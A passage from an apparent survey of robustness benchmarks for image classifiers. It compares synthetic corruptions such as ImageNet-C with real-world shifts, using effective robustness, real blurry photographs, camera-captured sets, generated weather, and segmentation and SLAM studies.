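Missing pixels in real images also tend to be grouped together. A faulty sensor column removes a line. JPEG files store the picture in blocks, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and decoding each block depends on the ones before it, so a damaged file or lost packet tends to spoil a run of blocks. Objects in front of the target hide connected areas. Ravula and colleagues' experiment instead masked 90% of the pixels in a scattered pattern, which is closer to the output of a device that deliberately measures only a random selection of pixels. The difference matters a great deal because scattered pixels, unlike an image with a solid gap, preserve a coarse thumbnail of the whole picture.

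### Effective robustness

In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues questioned whether progress on synthetic tests carried over to natural images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions. They called a shift natural if the test images were unmodified and synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness.

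Their natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and frames from videos. Models generally did worse on them than on the ImageNet test set, but models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also did better on the new images. To separate robustness from this general advantage, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 standard models, those trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. For clean accuracy $x$, the curve gives an expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ on the shifted images:

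$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=w\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and offset. The logarithms stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy beyond this expectation,

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models with 76% clean accuracy score 64% on the shifted images, and those with 74% score 61.5%. A new training method turns a 76% model into one that scores 74% on clean images and 63% on shifted ones. Its effective robustness is 1.5 points, the difference between 63% and the 61.5% of standard models with the same clean accuracy. But the original model scored 64% on the shifted images, so the method lowered its accuracy there by one point. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness and say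 a useful method should improve both measures. Relative mCE can give a better score to a classifier because it has little accuracy to lose, whereas effective robustness compares it with others of equal clean accuracy.

Many models had high effective robustness under corruptions, but few had any on ImageNetV2. Among models outside the standard group, the correlation between these two measures was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness under adversarial perturbations and on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

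Training on much larger datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, and it did not always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 models among them averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

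The low correlation is evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness, but it does not show that synthetic blur fails to predict real blur. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs and was not designed to be noisier or blurrier than ImageNet, so training a network to ignore noise has no obvious reason to help there. There was also little variation to predict, because the curve fitted the standard models almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding) and even models trained on vast datasets moved only a point or two away from it. Taori and colleagues say that particular corruptions may still predict particular natural shifts.

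### Real blurry photographs and other natural tests

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion using different natural images. One of their test sets corresponds directly to ImageNet-C's blur corruptions. It contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, which they collected by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". The table compares the average error under ImageNet-C's four blur types with the error on these photographs. Every network except the last is a version of ResNet-50.

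| Network | Error, synthetic blur (%) | Error, real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| Speckle noise in training | 62 | 56.9 |
| Self-attention layers | 62 | 56.5 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 classes | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
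| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.87, and every method that lowered one error also lowered the other. The improvements are much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real photographs. The larger network, ResNet-152, lowered it by 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 on real photographs. ResNet-152 and AugMix did equally well on real blur, although AugMix was four points ahead on synthetic blur. Mintun and colleagues' work on the resemblance between training and test corruptions suggests that image-altering methods may partly learn the style of synthetic blur. With 1,000 real photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain.

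The photographs also have no sharp originals for comparison. They may differ from ImageNet in framing, background or subject, so it is unclear how much of the 58.7% error is due to blur.

The other test sets from Hendrycks and colleagues mix changes in image quality with changes in content and style. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. StreetView StoreFronts tests whether a classifier can identify the type of business in a street photograph, and it varies the camera, year and country separately. DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a classifier can identify the clothes in a photograph, and it varies factors such as how much of a garment is hidden.

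| Test | Main change | Result for ResNet-50 | Best result from altering the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Style | Error rises from 7.9% to 63.9% | Error falls to 53.2% |
| StoreFronts, older camera | Image quality | Error rises from 27.2% to 28.6% | 28.0% |
| StoreFronts, France | Content | Error rises from 27.2% to 56.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepFashion, heavy occlusion | Part of the object hidden | Score falls from 77.6 to 41.2 | 43.2 |

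Images from the older camera raised the error so little that this test can't distinguish between methods. The error doubled on French shop fronts, and none of the methods reduced it much. This is unsurprising, because adding noise to training images does not teach a network what unfamiliar buildings look like.

Occlusion is the real-world counterpart of missing pixels. Erasing rectangles from training images raised the score on heavily occluded clothes by 1.4 points and the score on ordinary test images by 1.3. The network therefore improved slightly overall, with no clear sign that it had learned to handle occlusion in particular.

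Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on ImageNet-R and blurry photographs a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is too strong, because the results cover only one kind of distortion and one change of style. But Hendrycks and Taori's groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found 11.2 points of effective robustness. Training on synthetically altered images helped with blur and artistic style, where textures and fine detail differ from ImageNet's, but did little for new places, scenes or ordinary new photographs.

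### More realistic test images

One response has been to account for distance when corrupting images. Wang and colleagues list twelve corruption types in ImageNet-3DCC, including near and far focus, camera motion in two directions, fog that thickens with distance, low-light noise, bit errors and video compression. ImageNet photographs come without measured distances, so software has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates put blur or fog in the wrong place.

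Yang and colleagues compared eleven networks and training methods on ImageNet-C and the more realistic ImageNet-3DCC. Before they applied their own method, the ranking by mCE was the same on both benchmarks, apart from one tie on ImageNet-C. Their method lowered mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C but 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC. Both benchmarks are synthetic, so the agreement in ranking may partly reflect what they have in common.

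ImageNet-ES uses a camera instead. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes its 202,000 images, made by photographing 2,000 TinyImageNet pictures with the room light on or off and with varied camera settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the pictures were shown on a monitor, which gives off its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 images and uses prints and six kinds of lighting.

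In both sets, the camera took five pictures of each scene with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed settings, one for each combination of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. Across the fixed settings, sensitivity varies by a factor of 64, exposure time by 250 and the light passing through the lens by about 10, so image brightness would vary about 160,000-fold if the sensor could record it. Some of the pictures must be almost entirely black or white. An average over all 27 settings therefore measures tolerance of bad settings, and the automatic pictures are a better guide to ordinary use.

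These images contain real sensor noise and processing, which ImageNet-C lacks. But a monitor or print is flat and still, so the images lack depth-dependent blur and moving objects, and the original photograph was itself taken with another camera. The 2024 work also found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these shifts and that better camera settings could raise accuracy considerably. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* develops this idea with Lens, a system that adjusts the camera to each scene. Changing how images are captured may therefore prevent some of the accuracy loss seen in corruption tests.

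Image generators offer a third approach. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, started from Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text, and trained small sets of additional weights to add one change at a time, such as snow. With original weights $\theta$ and additional weights $\theta_{\text{shift}}$, the generator uses

$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{shift}},$$

and a larger $s$ gives heavier snow in otherwise much the same scene. The benchmark has 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Six of its fourteen changes are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles such as cartoon or tattoo, so its overall score mixes two kinds of robustness. Because a strong change can destroy the object, an automatic filter removes images that no longer appear to show the class. In a user study, 1% of the remaining images still showed the wrong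 thing.

Because the strength is adjustable, researchers can record the strength at which each model first fails. The rankings of more than 40 classifiers sometimes changed with strength. For example, one vision transformer outperformed the other architectures under a light painting style but did worse than them under a heavy one.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real photographs from OOD-CV, which labels snow, rain and fog separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary images. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, most in fog, but remained higher than on the real weather photographs. They attribute the difference to other faults in the real photographs, such as noise and small image size. This is plausible, but a deployed classifier would face those faults too. The generated weather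 may also be easier to classify than real weather. Because the comparison used only one network, it cannot show whether generated images rank models correctly.

An easier option is to adjust synthetic weather until it matches real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps each severity of rain and snow between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images on selected measures of appearance. According to its documentation, this check does not cover whether models would rank in the same order on real weather. Matching appearance rules out absurd severities, but two images with the same average contrast can still have different details degraded.

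### Do synthetic scores rank models correctly?

Two recent studies test the ranking directly, though neither tests image classification. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear street photographs, and tested them on Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which has real street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

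| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average corruption score is a useful guide to real-world performance, and the worst score over the fifteen types was a slightly better one. Scores on individual corruptions are less dependable. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is no evidence that it tests the condition it names. Brightness scores matched performance at night poorly because ImageNet-C's brightness change makes pictures lighter. Synthetic fog's poor result is consistent with the physics of fog, since distance varies far more in a street than in a typical ImageNet photograph.

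The evidence from Agnihotri and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that researchers can compare models on synthetic corruptions instead of photographing bad weather. Their correlations use raw scores, so a model that is better at segmentation in general will tend to score higher on both the synthetic and the real-world test. Correlating effective robustness on the two tests would show whether synthetic corruptions predict anything beyond what clean accuracy does.

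Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, examined systems that estimate a camera's position from video while mapping the surroundings. They altered one recorded drive in 115 ways and compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, by how far the estimated path deviated from the true one. Which tracker was more accurate depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons with ordinary image corruptions such as noise and brightness, while DROID-SLAM did in all 33 comparisons with corruptions that took distance or scene structure into account.

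They then tested both trackers on real drives in matching conditions. The table shows DROID-SLAM's advantage in metres. Values for combined corruptions are averages over five severities.

| Real condition | Combined synthetic corruption | Advantage, synthetic (m) | Advantage, real (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and contrast | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | 2.27 | 5.15 |
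| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The order held in two conditions and reversed in the evening. Thomas and colleagues point out that changing brightness and contrast leaves out camera noise, automatic exposure, headlights, uneven lighting and motion blur. But with only three conditions, the synthetic and real orders would agree in at least two of them half the time even if each match were a coin toss. The real drives also followed different routes from the synthetic one, so differences in landscape could explain some of the results. The stronger finding is that two reasonable sets of synthetic corruptions favoured different systems.

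For classification, a smaller comparison of the same kind tested ten networks on blurry photographs. Its results support the ranking, but only for blur and for networks from 2020 or earlier. ImageNet-ES could support a stronger test because it shows the same objects under many camera settings. Researchers could measure each classifier's drop in accuracy from clean photographs to noisy or badly exposed versions of them, then check whether its drop under matching ImageNet-C corruptions predicts this better than clean accuracy alone. The test should include models with similar clean accuracy, since users most need the corruption score when choosing between such models.

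### Do they predict the size of a loss or gain?

The evidence on size is much less favourable. Yang and colleagues tested their training method with six segmentation networks on both synthetic corruptions and ACDC. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent.

| Network | Gain under synthetic corruptions (points) | Gain in real bad weather and at night (points) |
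|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |

The average gain was about 4 points on synthetic corruptions and 0.9 on real conditions. Mask2Former had the largest synthetic gain but became slightly worse on real images. Without the method, however, the synthetic test ranked the six networks fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A benchmark can therefore show which of two quite different networks is better and still give misleading results for a method developed to do well on it.

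The six real results cover few conditions, and night scenes affect them strongly. Mask2Former improved by about one point in fog and snow but lost nearly two at night. The fifteen synthetic types include noise, blur and compression, which ACDC does not test separately, so some of the larger synthetic gain may come from improvement on faults that the real images lack. Even so, a developer whose vehicles drive through fog and darkness could not have predicted the real gain from the synthetic one.

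Predicting an absolute loss is even harder, because it depends on how strong the real distortion is, and severity numbers have no fixed physical meaning. In the mapping study, DROID-SLAM's error under synthetic rain fell from 111.9 metres at severity 1 to 87.9 metres at severity 5. None of the synthetic settings predicted the absolute error on real drives.

Forecasting a classifier's accuracy on a particular camera's images would require measurements from that camera. An engineer could photograph test charts in different light, measure the noise before and after processing, and build corruptions that reproduce it. The engineer would then need to check the forecast on labeled real images, because a correct noise model can still leave out glare, dirt on the lens or unusual subjects.

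### Can they show that a system is safe?

A safety claim also depends on how often each condition occurs, how harmful each mistake is and what happens after it. ImageNet-C contains none of this information. A classifier with excellent average accuracy could still be unsafe if its few errors all occur on images of pedestrians at dusk.

The mapping study shows why the kind of failure matters. ORB-SLAM2, an older system that tracks distinctive points, returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 attempts with ordinary image corruptions. The two learned trackers always returned a path, but under the more realistic corruptions it was often more than 100 metres from the true one. A vehicle can switch to another sensor when its position is missing, while a confident but wrong position may go unnoticed. An ordinary image classifier is like the learned trackers because it outputs a class however poor the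 image is.

Classifiers can also fail in deployment for reasons that a corruption test does not cover. Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems for detecting diabetic eye disease that did worse in Thai clinics than in the laboratory. In a milder example, errors doubled on the French shop fronts, even though those photographs were taken in the same year and with the same camera system as the training images.

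Direct evidence that a classifier is safe has to come from the place where it will be used. To show with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than one image in 1,000 in a given condition, a developer needs about 3,000 independent labelled images from that condition, all classified correctly. Frames from one foggy drive would not be independent, because they share the same fog, road and camera.
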